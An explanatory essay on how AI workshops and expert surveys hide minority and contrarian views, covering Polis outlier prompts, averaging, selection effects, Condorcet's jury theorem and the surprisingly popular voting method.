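# Eliciting minority and contrarian views about AI in workshops

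## Asking a workshop for its outlier opinions

When people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) hold a workshop, they usually produce a list of points on which most of them agreed. Eliciting minority and contrarian views means deliberately asking them for the opinions that the list omits. Some of these opinions are rare, while others are common but held by people who stay silent or think they are alone. Officials and others who use a workshop's results as evidence about AI have reason to want to know what else the participants thought.

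The Collective Intelligence Project's web page *Your Outlier Opinions on AI* comes from a small attempt to collect such opinions at an AI workshop. The organisers had overheard people's conversations there for two days and wanted a record. They asked participants, "What are your outlier opinions about AI?", and explained that they meant an opinion about institutions, the balance of power, regulation or next steps that the participant thought would be "least common / most under-appreciated by others here". They asked participants to type their answers into Polis and come back through the day to vote on one another's. Polis is open-source software in which people submit short statements and vote to agree with, disagree with or pass on each other's. It uses the votes to sort participants who voted alike into opinion groups and to identify the statements that unite or divide them.

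The organisers promised that votes would be anonymous, but they did not explicitly promise anonymity to people who wrote statements. In a small room, a statement's phrasing can reveal who wrote it. The organisers also suggested that anyone who almost agreed with a statement rewrite it until they did agree, then submit the new version. They warned that the resulting map of opinion could not be fully representative.

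The Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit behind the exercise, describes itself in its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) as an R&D lab for "collective governance models". Much of its work involves presenting public opinion to the companies and governments that make decisions about AI. Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched it with a white paper and a post in which they invited the effective altruism community to collaborate and looked forward to "productive worldview disagreements". Divya Siddarth is the executive director, according to the project's *About CIP*, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, is a senior research fellow.

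The workshop's identity and date are unknown. The organisation has helped to run several workshops, including one on reimagining democracy at Johns Hopkins University's Washington campus in 2024 and one on alignment at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, but nothing links the exercise to either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, a list of its 2023 pilots, does not include it. Much of the explanatory text is almost identical to that in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Share your views on Generative AI*, a Polis page for the second Summit for Democracy, but organisers can reuse a template in any year, so the similarity does not establish when the workshop took place.

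The statements are also missing. The page links to a live report of the votes, but no results or evaluation of the exercise were found. The exercise is worth studying for its design, but it gives no evidence on whether the design works.

### What workshops usually report

In January 2025 the organisation Fathom brought 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society to Middleburg, Virginia. As workshop reports usually do, Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops Report 2025* (2025) opens with the ideas that won broad support. It reports "particularly strong consensus" on two of them: that the United States must lead the world in AI, and that society needs literacy and education programmes.

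A workshop that votes in Polis can end up with much the same result. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) reports on a meeting about AI and democracy in Seoul on 5 July 2026, which ended with a poll of the group. In the poll, 57 participants cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements, or about 20 votes per person. The published account describes only two of the 33 statements, under the heading "Where Participants Converged". The statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they meet real political incentives. The one with the most disagreement was a prediction that by 2036 humans will be better off handing decisions to AI agents, because people don't know what they want. The account leaves out how many participants, if any, agreed with that prediction, and their reasons.

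The Collective Intelligence Project has also mostly found agreement, at least among the general public. *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), its review of its first nine months of public consultations on AI, reports only a few divisive statements for every few hundred consensus ones. The public may really agree this much, but editing may also have affected the ratio. In a process with OpenAI, the staff rephrased or deleted certain kinds of statement, including those they could not act on. The example they give is a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", which looks very much like an outlier opinion. The review gives no count of such edits, so readers can't tell how much they changed the ratio.

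The wording of the outlier prompt departs from what the same organisation had used, with the same software, for the Summit for Democracy. There it had asked people to share their thoughts on the impact of generative AI, with helper questions such as how the technology might change what people treat as knowledge or truth. Participants needed an opinion about AI to answer that, but to answer the outlier prompt they also need an opinion about the other participants.

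### Two judgements in one prompt

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about a question, for example that governments should license large AI models. A second-order belief is what a person thinks the others in the group believe, for example that few of them want licensing. To answer the outlier prompt, a participant has to go through their first-order beliefs about AI and use their second-order beliefs to pick one they think few others share.

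If participants take the prompt literally, each submits the belief they expect the smallest share of the room to agree with. The vote then estimates the share that does agree. The organisers never ask participants what share they expected, so the only evidence of those expectations is which statements they chose to submit.

If 60% of voters agree with a statement, the person who submitted it probably underestimated how many others shared the opinion. But they may have known that most people would agree, since they were asked for their "least common" opinion, and someone whose opinions are all mainstream still has one that is less common than the rest. The vote also doesn't show whether the other participants underestimated it too. To find that out, the organisers would have needed everyone to guess the level of agreement, but they collected only votes.

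Another difficulty with the prompt is that the organisers join "least common" and "most under-appreciated" with a slash, as if they were the same property. A view is uncommon if few people hold it, and under-appreciated if it gets less attention than the reasons for it deserve. Some views are rare because people have looked at them carefully and found them bad, and these already get all the attention they should. A view that everyone in the room would agree with can still be under-appreciated if nobody ever brings it up.

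Participants will submit odd views if they follow the words before the slash and neglected views if they follow the words after it. Polis votes don't distinguish between the two. They can show that a view is rare among those who voted, but they come without reasons, and no vote count can establish that a view deserves more attention than it gets.

### A room of thirty people

This section distinguishes five terms. A *consensus* is a position that most members of a group endorse when asked, for whatever reason. In a group of thirty, each person may have weighed the evidence, or twenty-nine may have followed the first to speak. A *minority view* is a position that fewer than half of the group hold, whether or not the holders know it. Both terms describe first-order beliefs, and an honest vote of the whole group can identify either one.

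An *outlier opinion* is a position whose holder expects few others in the room to share it. It still counts as an outlier opinion if the holder is wrong about that. A *contrarian view* is a position that its holder presents as opposed to the prevailing one. Many people hold minority views without wishing to oppose anyone, and a contrarian may attack a position that no one present accepts. An *under-appreciated view* gets less attention than its supporting reasons warrant, whether it is rare or common.

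A hypothetical example shows how the terms differ. Thirty people have spent two days at a workshop on AI policy. They each guess how many of the thirty will agree with each statement, then vote anonymously, marking every statement "agree" or "disagree". For simplicity, those who agree with a statement and those who disagree with it make the same guess on average.

| Statement | Number who agree | Average guess | In the discussion |
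| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments should take over the leading AI companies | 2 | 2 | Came up once |
| AI companies will drop their voluntary safety pledges when these cost them money | 19 | 6 | Rarely came up |
| A treaty between states is the best next step | 7 | 21 | Came up constantly |
| Somebody must fund the bodies that test AI models once their first grants run out | 26 | 25 | Never came up |

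The statement about the takeover of AI companies expresses a minority view, which is also an outlier opinion for the two people who hold it. Whether they are contrarians depends on whether they argue for it against the rest of the room or only mention it when asked. The outlier prompt will easily elicit this statement, but the vote on it will teach the room almost nothing, since everybody already knew the view was rare. Anything there is to learn would be in the two people's reasons, which the vote doesn't collect.

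Nineteen people agree with the statement about safety pledges but think they are in a small minority, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The statement is an outlier opinion to each of them, yet it is also a consensus by the definition above, because most of the room endorses it when asked. An anonymous vote is most useful in this situation, since the count alone corrects the mistake. The Computational Democracy Project, the US organisation that created Polis, makes a similar point to reassure organisers who are nervous about extreme opinions. Its *Extremism* questions whether anyone can call a comment extreme if half of a population turns out to agree with it, and advises leaving such comments in unless they are abusive or hateful. It offers no data on how often a supposedly extreme opinion turns out to be popular.

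Nobody realises that the treaty is a minority view. Its seven supporters each expect most of the room to agree, so they have no reason to offer it as an outlier opinion. The prompt can still expose the error through the people who disagree. Twenty-three people reject the claim that a treaty is the best next step, but on average they think that only nine do. One of them may well submit "a treaty is not the best next step", and the votes will then show everyone that the treaty has only seven supporters. When everyone takes a side, the denial of any rare view that people think is common will itself be a common view that people think is rare. But someone has to think of submitting the denial, and a person who feels outnumbered on a subject that came up constantly may prefer not to raise it again.

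There is an unspoken consensus for funding the testing bodies. It is neither a minority view nor an outlier opinion, and people's guesses about how many others agree are nearly right. A participant looking for their least common belief will pass over it, but one looking for their most under-appreciated belief might submit it, and 26 people would then agree. The Polis report would list it with the room's other points of agreement, and a reader could easily dismiss it as obvious, although nobody had said it in two days.

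The table has no column for under-appreciated views because the votes and guesses can't show which views are under-appreciated. Any of the four statements might be. For example, public ownership of AI companies might have better arguments behind it than participants have noticed, or they might have considered it fairly the one time it came up.

The word "here" in the prompt matters because whether an opinion is an outlier depends on who is in the room. In Seoul, the prediction that people will do better by handing decisions to AI agents was the most rejected of the 33 statements. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports on a series of dialogues with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, in which 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Someone could consistently accept the second statement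 and reject the first. Still, a participant who defended AI decision-making in Seoul might have felt like an outlier while holding a view close to a majority opinion elsewhere.

Three questions remain about asking a group in this way. First, how does a consensus hide views when the people who hold them are in the room? Second, are the hidden views worth having? The two people who want governments to take over AI companies may be wrong, and discussing their view takes time from other topics. Third, how can an organiser draw out the views that are worth having, if a prompt for outlier opinions elicits the doubts about safety pledges but can miss the testing bodies altogether?

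## What a consensus figure leaves out

A summary can lose people's views even when everyone has spoken up, answered honestly and guessed correctly what the others think. For example, if two groups hold opposing views, the average falls between them and may match no one's view.

### An average close to zero

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees before they met. The Summit is a small meeting for leading figures in work on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. Respondents rated whether people working on these risks should direct more or fewer resources to various problems, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). For misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control to pursue goals nobody meant to give them, the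 mean answer was −0.14.

Anyone who saw only that figure would think the attendees were content with the current level of effort. But 59 answers with a mean of −0.14 add up to about −8, and very different rooms can produce that total. Here are three invented ones:

| Room | Much less | Less | No change | More | Much more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly everyone is content | 0 | 8 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
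| Two mild camps | 0 | 30 | 7 | 22 | 0 |
| Two fierce camps | 26 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 22 |

The real answers can't have looked like the first row, because respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The attendees were therefore disagreeing partly about when AGI would arrive, and a funder with a firm opinion about the date would do better to follow the camp that shares it than the average of both.

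The question itself may have caused some of the split. In the public comments on the results, one critic guessed that some attendees had asked for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget in which any increase requires a cut elsewhere. The organisers found the split only because they had asked about timelines and sorted the answers by them, so they would have missed a division over something they hadn't asked about.

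The research organisation AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, found a similar pattern on a different subject in its newest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the survey asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. An average of these answers would fall near the current pace, which was the least popular choice.

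The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from their mean, gives some warning of this. On a scale from 1 to 5, it is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, about 1.4 if the answers spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the group sits at each end. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements. On "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", 42% agreed, and the standard deviation was 1.31, close to that of an even spread. The mean was 2.98, almost exactly neutral, so a reader given only the mean would think that most of the experts had no view either way.

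The standard deviation still doesn't show how a room is divided. Suppose that 20 people in a room of 40 answer 2 and the other 20 answer 4. In a second room, 30 people answer 3, five answer 1 and five answer 5. Both rooms have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, but the first is evenly split and the second is mostly neutral with a few people at the extremes. A reader needs to know how many people gave each answer to tell the two rooms apart.

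Breaking results down by group also helps if the groups are large enough. On the same statement, AI safety researchers in Field's sample averaged 1.86 and other academics 3.18. But the averages he gives for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Seven people would barely move the overall mean, and they are too few to tell us much about safety researchers in general.

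For the Summit's estimates of existential risk, the organisers did publish the spread. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100:

- The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.
- The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%.
- Nine of the 59 respondents answered 70% or more.

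"AI safety leaders put the risk at 25%" would report the median fairly but leave out those nine people. It would also hide differences in what the respondents meant, since two people who both wrote 25% may have been worried about different things. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make for a bad future. Another took disempowerment to mean a future that preserves few or none of our values.

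People who ask a chatbot for the expert view may get a typical estimate without learning how widely experts disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts extinction question. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The paper warns against treating the models as 241 independent judges, since they probably absorbed the published polls during training.

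### Who was in the room

The Summit survey's most strongly supported result was that the community should put more effort into work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The mean response was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more effort. Some critics objected to the guest list. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly for their sympathy with one cluster of ideas and had given them a reading list with memos by prominent members of that cluster, several of which promoted this priority. The critic said the organisers had then presented these guests' answers as agreement among the field's leaders. The critic's personal impression was that the cluster made up perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

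The survey's author conceded that the group was selected, as one would expect at an event on existential risk, and that some people had answered after reading the memos. But the organisers had soon begun to rank memos by attendees' votes, which heavily favoured those about the risks of AI that does what its controllers want. Some memos the organisers had highlighted from the start did less well. The author also thought many people had probably answered before they read anything, but did not have full data to show it.

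This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the reading list, but it doesn't help with the one about invitations, because people invited because they sympathize with an idea will also vote for memos that defend it.

Another commenter proposed a more useful test of a guest list, which was whether the organisers had invited the few people in each school of thought who most strongly criticise the consensus. The commenter named five schools, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that the event had decent representation from about two and a half of the five.

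Who answers a survey can greatly change the resulting figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that answered a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, describes that survey of 2,778 researchers. The table compares both with the Summit and the newest AI Impacts survey.

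| Who estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard audience, before the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 25% | 34.1% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | 5% | 16.2% |

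Selection doesn't explain all of this. The Harvard organisers changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank, and asked more than two years after the 2023 survey, by which time AI had advanced a great deal. The Summit's organisers set a deadline of 2100. Still, people who choose to spend an evening or a weekend on existential risk are likely to be more worried about it than people who published a paper on machine learning.

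The researchers in the bottom two rows are a selected group too. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in any of six leading venues, and about 10% responded. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in those venues.

Organisers can at least disclose how their group was selected. The nonprofit Palisade Research recently published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented.

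### One worry or a probability

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. The team concluded that AI researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and that public debate overemphasizes existential risk.

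AI Impacts surveyed a similar population about five months later, and the results left a very different impression. The survey asked researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Across three versions of the question, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Both results can be true. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% and is almost certain that AI will flood elections with fabricated videos. Asked for her single greatest worry, she may well name the videos, which are an immediate problem that she sees every day. If AI Impacts asks her for the probability of extinction, she writes 10%. Both answers are honest, and a journalist could use her as evidence for either headline.

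AI Impacts' survey results suggest that many researchers are like her. When it asked respondents to rate how concerning various scenarios were over the next thirty years, 83% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46% did about powerful AI with badly set goals. If each respondent could have named only one worry, far more would probably have chosen misinformation than misaligned AI, and the results could have left out the concerns of most of that 46%.

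The 3.4% figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues defined their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although AI Impacts' question covers disempowerment and many people fear extinction because they fear losing control. Since one answer could fall into as many as three categories, the combined share is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Even at the top of that range, over nine in ten researchers named something else.

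O'Donovan and colleagues object to the probability question itself. In their view, asking it treats researchers as people with privileged access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author answers critics of the series in general, and says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method's robustness. O'Donovan and colleagues' objection has some force, since a person who thinks the question meaningless can only skip it or write down a number. But asking for one worry has a similar defect, because it discards everything the respondent would have put second.

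Other surveys show how much the format matters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) surveyed 272 experts using a Delphi process, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers in between. When the experts each picked their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, no risk was chosen by more than 26.8% of them. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth on that list but twentieth for severity. The comparison is imperfect because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but could choose any three as their greatest concerns.

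In the newest AI Impacts survey, a change of wording moved a forecast by more than half a century. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. A workshop that asked only one of these questions would report only one of these dates, and its readers would have no way to infer the other.

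### Agreement without shared reasons

Among the experts Field surveyed, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two statements are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve some attention. The apparent consensus of 77% therefore includes both people who want researchers to pay some attention to the problem and people who think it should take priority over almost everything else.

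Field found that his respondents clustered into two groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that may come to protect itself. The first group was less familiar with AI safety terms, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. His evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing one central term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, and he recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety. It is just as possible that people learn the terms because they already worry about AI.

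In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They broke each argument into premises of five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. Then they compared speakers who had reached opposing conclusions.

One of their examples is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio. Both say that AI will eliminate jobs, so both would vote for that statement in a workshop poll, and it would count as common ground. But they disagree about whether the gains will end up in few hands, whether the labour market will correct itself without new policy, and whether the change is worth the loss of stability, so they would stop agreeing as soon as someone at the workshop proposed a policy.

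The same could happen to the nineteen people in the hypothetical workshop who expect AI companies to drop their voluntary safety pledges. Some may want laws to replace the pledges, and others may think the pledges were never worth having.

People can also seem to disagree when they don't. Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and tested whether one person could consistently hold both. They found that 82% of the pairs were incompatible on existential risk, 37% on employment, and 26% on human relationships. Much of the apparent dispute about jobs may therefore be people making different points that could all be right.

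The disputes over existential risk and jobs were mainly about forecasts and causes, which evidence can in principle settle. The dispute over relationships with AI companions depended more on values and definitions. An organiser needs to know which kind of dispute it is to decide whether to seek more data or start negotiating, and a vote count cannot show this.

The method is limited because podcast guests are another selected group, and the reasons they give on air may not be why they hold their views. For 76% of the conclusions, the models also had to fill in at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers.

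### Ice sheets and usable numbers

Climate scientists have argued about the same problem for longer. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The panel stated in its report that this range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists understood them too poorly to estimate their effect.

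Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that numerical estimates of the expected outcome stick in policymakers' minds, but that policymakers also need to understand the more extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or play down. They wanted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to publish the range of its members' views and the points on which they had disagreed.

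In *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy*, Granger Morgan (2014) advises analysts to be wary of averaging experts' judgements when the experts disagree about how the world works. It is often better to work through the decision separately with each expert's judgements and see whether the disagreement changes the answer.

The obvious reply is that policymakers need a summary they can use. A minister can't read 59 sets of answers, and one who would rather do nothing can pick the least worried expert from a list. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers, and takes them to show that the field can't agree on anything.

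One of his readers answered that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance justify much the same policy, since either is far too high. This is more or less Morgan's test. If the reader is right, much of the spread doesn't matter to the decision, and a single figure does little harm. The spread does matter for the Summit's question about resources, because the two camps recommended opposite changes and their average was hardly any change. A minister could still have been told in one sentence that those who expect AGI by 2032 lean towards more work on misaligned AI and those who expect it later lean towards less.

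## When the majority is right and when a minority knows better

A minister who learns that the experts disagree still has to decide whom to believe. The usual answer is to side with the majority. The mathematical case for this is strong, but it depends on assumptions that a workshop can easily violate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how reliable a majority vote is on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

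The group doesn't have to be large. If each voter is right with probability 0.7, a majority of three voters is right 78% of the time, and a majority of 21 about 97%. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time may well show more tails than heads in three tosses, but it almost never will in a thousand.

In such a room there would be little reason to listen to dissenters, at least for finding the answer. If both answers looked equally likely beforehand and the 21 people vote 15 to 6, the odds that the majority is right are about 2,000 to 1.

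The theorem also works in reverse. Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) point out in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* that if each voter is right less than half the time, the majority's chance of being right falls towards zero as the group grows. If each voter's chance of being right is 0.3 instead of 0.7, the majority in a group of 21 is wrong about 97% of the time. This can happen to sensible people when the answer that seems obvious is false.

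### Errors that go together

A secret ballot stops people from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why their errors can still be correlated. People who have never met may have read the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. If all the jurors in a trial believed the same lying witness, they will tend to be wrong together.

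Suppose our 21 voters take their opinions from three newsletters, with seven readers each, and each newsletter is right with probability 0.7. This leaves only three votes in effect, and the majority is right 78% of the time instead of 97%. If everyone reads the same newsletter, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than asking one person. The same thing happens when people follow those who spoke before them, as in an information cascade.

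Adding voters doesn't correct for misleading evidence that they all share. Suppose the shared evidence is sound five times in six, and each voter is then right with probability 0.8. When the evidence is misleading, each is right with probability 0.2. Overall, each voter is still right 70% of the time, but a majority vote among 21 people is right only about 83% of the time. A majority vote among a million does no better, because the evidence points the right way only five-sixths of the time.

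The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a revised theorem for cases like this one. It assumes that voters err independently given their shared evidence, and that this evidence helps them by any given amount more often than it misleads them by that amount. The majority is still more reliable in larger groups, but its reliability levels off below certainty unless the evidence never misleads.

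In this example, about 80% of a large room will vote for the right answer if the evidence is sound and for the wrong answer if it is misleading. The majority is still the better bet, at odds of five to one, but someone who sees only the 80–20 split can't tell when the dissenters are right.

### What an outlier does to an average

Workshops also collect numbers, such as the year in which people expect AI to reach some level of ability. An exact identity connects the error of the average forecast to the errors of the people who made it:

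squared error of the average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) notes that the social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem and uses it to argue that diversity is valuable when groups reason together.

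Suppose three people forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2030, 2034 and 2044. Their mean is 2036, and 2044 is the outlier. The table shows what happens if the milestone arrives in 2042 and if it arrives in 2032.

| | Truth is 2042 | Truth is 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average squared individual error | 70.67 | 50.67 |
| Variance of the estimates | 34.67 | 34.67 |
| Squared error of the average | 36 | 16 |
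| Squared error after dropping 2044 | 100 | 0 |

If the truth is 2042, the squared error of the average forecast is 36, which equals the average individual squared error (70.67) minus the variance of the forecasts (34.67). Dropping the outlier moves the average from 2036 back to 2032 and raises its squared error from 36 to 100. If the truth is 2032, dropping the outlier lowers the squared error from 16 to 0.

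In both cases the outlier is eight years from the mean and the variance is 34.67, because neither calculation uses the date the milestone actually arrives. So nobody can tell from a forecast's distance from the mean whether including it helps. Here, including the outlier helps if the milestone arrives after 2034 and does harm if it arrives earlier, and the organiser doesn't know in advance which will happen.

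*The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* warns that the identity links more variety to more accuracy only among groups with the same average individual error, a condition people often overlook. It also warns that adding diversity often increases that error. Suppose the third person had said 2060 instead of 2044, and the truth is 2032. The variance rises from 34.67 to 176.89, but the average individual error rises by more, so the squared error of the average goes up from 16 to about 87.

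*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the political theorist Hélène Landemore for overlooking this. She had written that one more unit of diversity reduces a crowd's error by as much as one more unit of average ability. The paper objects that both terms of the identity depend on the same estimates, so changing one may also change the other. This doesn't refute the case for diverse groups, but it does mean that an organiser can't improve a forecast just by inviting people who will say something extreme.

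The identity also guarantees less than the phrase "wisdom of crowds" suggests. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the average's squared error is guaranteed only to be no greater than the individuals' mean squared error. In our example, if the truth is 2032, the average misses by four years, while two of the three forecasters miss by only two.

Correlated errors limit averages as they limit votes. In a set of slides, Page gives a formula for the squared error that we should expect from the average of n forecasts:

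expected squared error = bias² + variance/n + (n − 1)/n × covariance

The bias is the forecasters' shared tendency to miss in one direction, the variance is how much each one's error varies, and the covariance is how much two forecasters' errors vary together. Suppose there is no bias, each forecaster is typically off by ten years (a variance of 100), and the covariance is 50. The average of ten forecasts then has an expected squared error of 55, and the average of a thousand has one of about 50, a typical miss of about seven years. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would barely reduce this error, but adding people who are about as accurate and whose errors are less correlated with the others' would reduce it further.

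Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in *The Error of Crowds* (2007). Averaging reduces the expected error only because squaring the errors gives large misses so much weight. Suppose a forecast is useful only if it falls within a year of the truth, and the milestone arrives in 2030. The average, 2036, is then useless, but a forecaster picked at random has a one-in-three chance of being right. Yudkowsky also argued that sharing thoughts and arguing over differences is not like taking averages. In a workshop, the person who said 2044 can explain why, and the others can then change their forecasts or keep them. That may be more useful than adding one more number to the mean.

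### Asking people to predict the vote

An ordinary vote collects what people believe but not what they know about other people's beliefs. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to use both. An organiser would follow these steps:

1. Ask everyone to answer the question.
2. Ask everyone to predict what share of the group will give each answer.
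3. Average the predictions and compare them with the actual shares.
4. Choose the answer that more people gave than the group predicted on average.

The surprisingly popular answer is the one that gets a larger share of the votes than participants predicted. If there are only two answers, the other must fall short of its predicted share by the same amount.

The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answer yes probably know only that Philadelphia is large and historic, and they expect almost everyone to agree with them. People who answer no probably know that Harrisburg is the capital and that many others don't know this, so they expect to be in the minority. Because both groups predict a large yes vote, the actual yes vote falls short of the average prediction, and "no" is the surprisingly popular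 answer.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 60% of people vote yes and predict that 90% will, while 40% vote no and predict that 60% will vote yes. The average prediction is 78% yes and 22% no. "No" wins because its actual share, 40%, is 18 points higher than predicted.

The method can select the majority's answer too. Prelec and colleagues also asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Most people said yes, and more people said it than the group had predicted, so the method selected yes.

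In a hypothetical workshop, forty people vote on the statement "The answers to a widely used safety test have leaked into the training data of the models it is meant to test". Twelve people, or 30%, agree. On average, those twelve predict that 22% will agree and the other 28 predict 12%, so the average prediction across all forty is 15%. "Agree" got twice its predicted share, while "disagree" got 70% when 85% was predicted. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore that the leak happened, although a majority vote would reject the statement.

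This makes sense if the twelve have seen evidence of the leak and know that most people in the room haven't. The people who haven't seen it don't know they are missing anything, so they predict that few will agree.

The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose 30% of the room would agree with the statement if it were true, and 6% if it were false. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which world they are in, so they predict that the share who agree will be somewhere in between. Someone who gives the statement a two-in-three chance of being true predicts 22%, since two-thirds of 30 plus one-third of 6 is 22. Someone who gives it a one-in-four chance predicts 12%.

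If the statement is true, 30% will agree, and everyone who isn't certain it's true will have predicted a lower figure. If it is false, 6% will agree, and everyone who isn't certain it's false will have predicted a higher figure. In either case, more people choose the correct answer than the average prediction, whether or not it has a majority.

### How well the method did

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions. Students judged statements about American state capitals, online workers answered trivia questions, dermatologists classified skin lesions as benign or malignant, and art professionals and students guessed the prices of modern artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on the state capitals and 14% on the trivia.

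The art prices show that the surprisingly popular method can correct mistakes people make because they all rely on the same general fact. Everyone knows that most artworks are cheap, so people tend to guess low when they see an unfamiliar one. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

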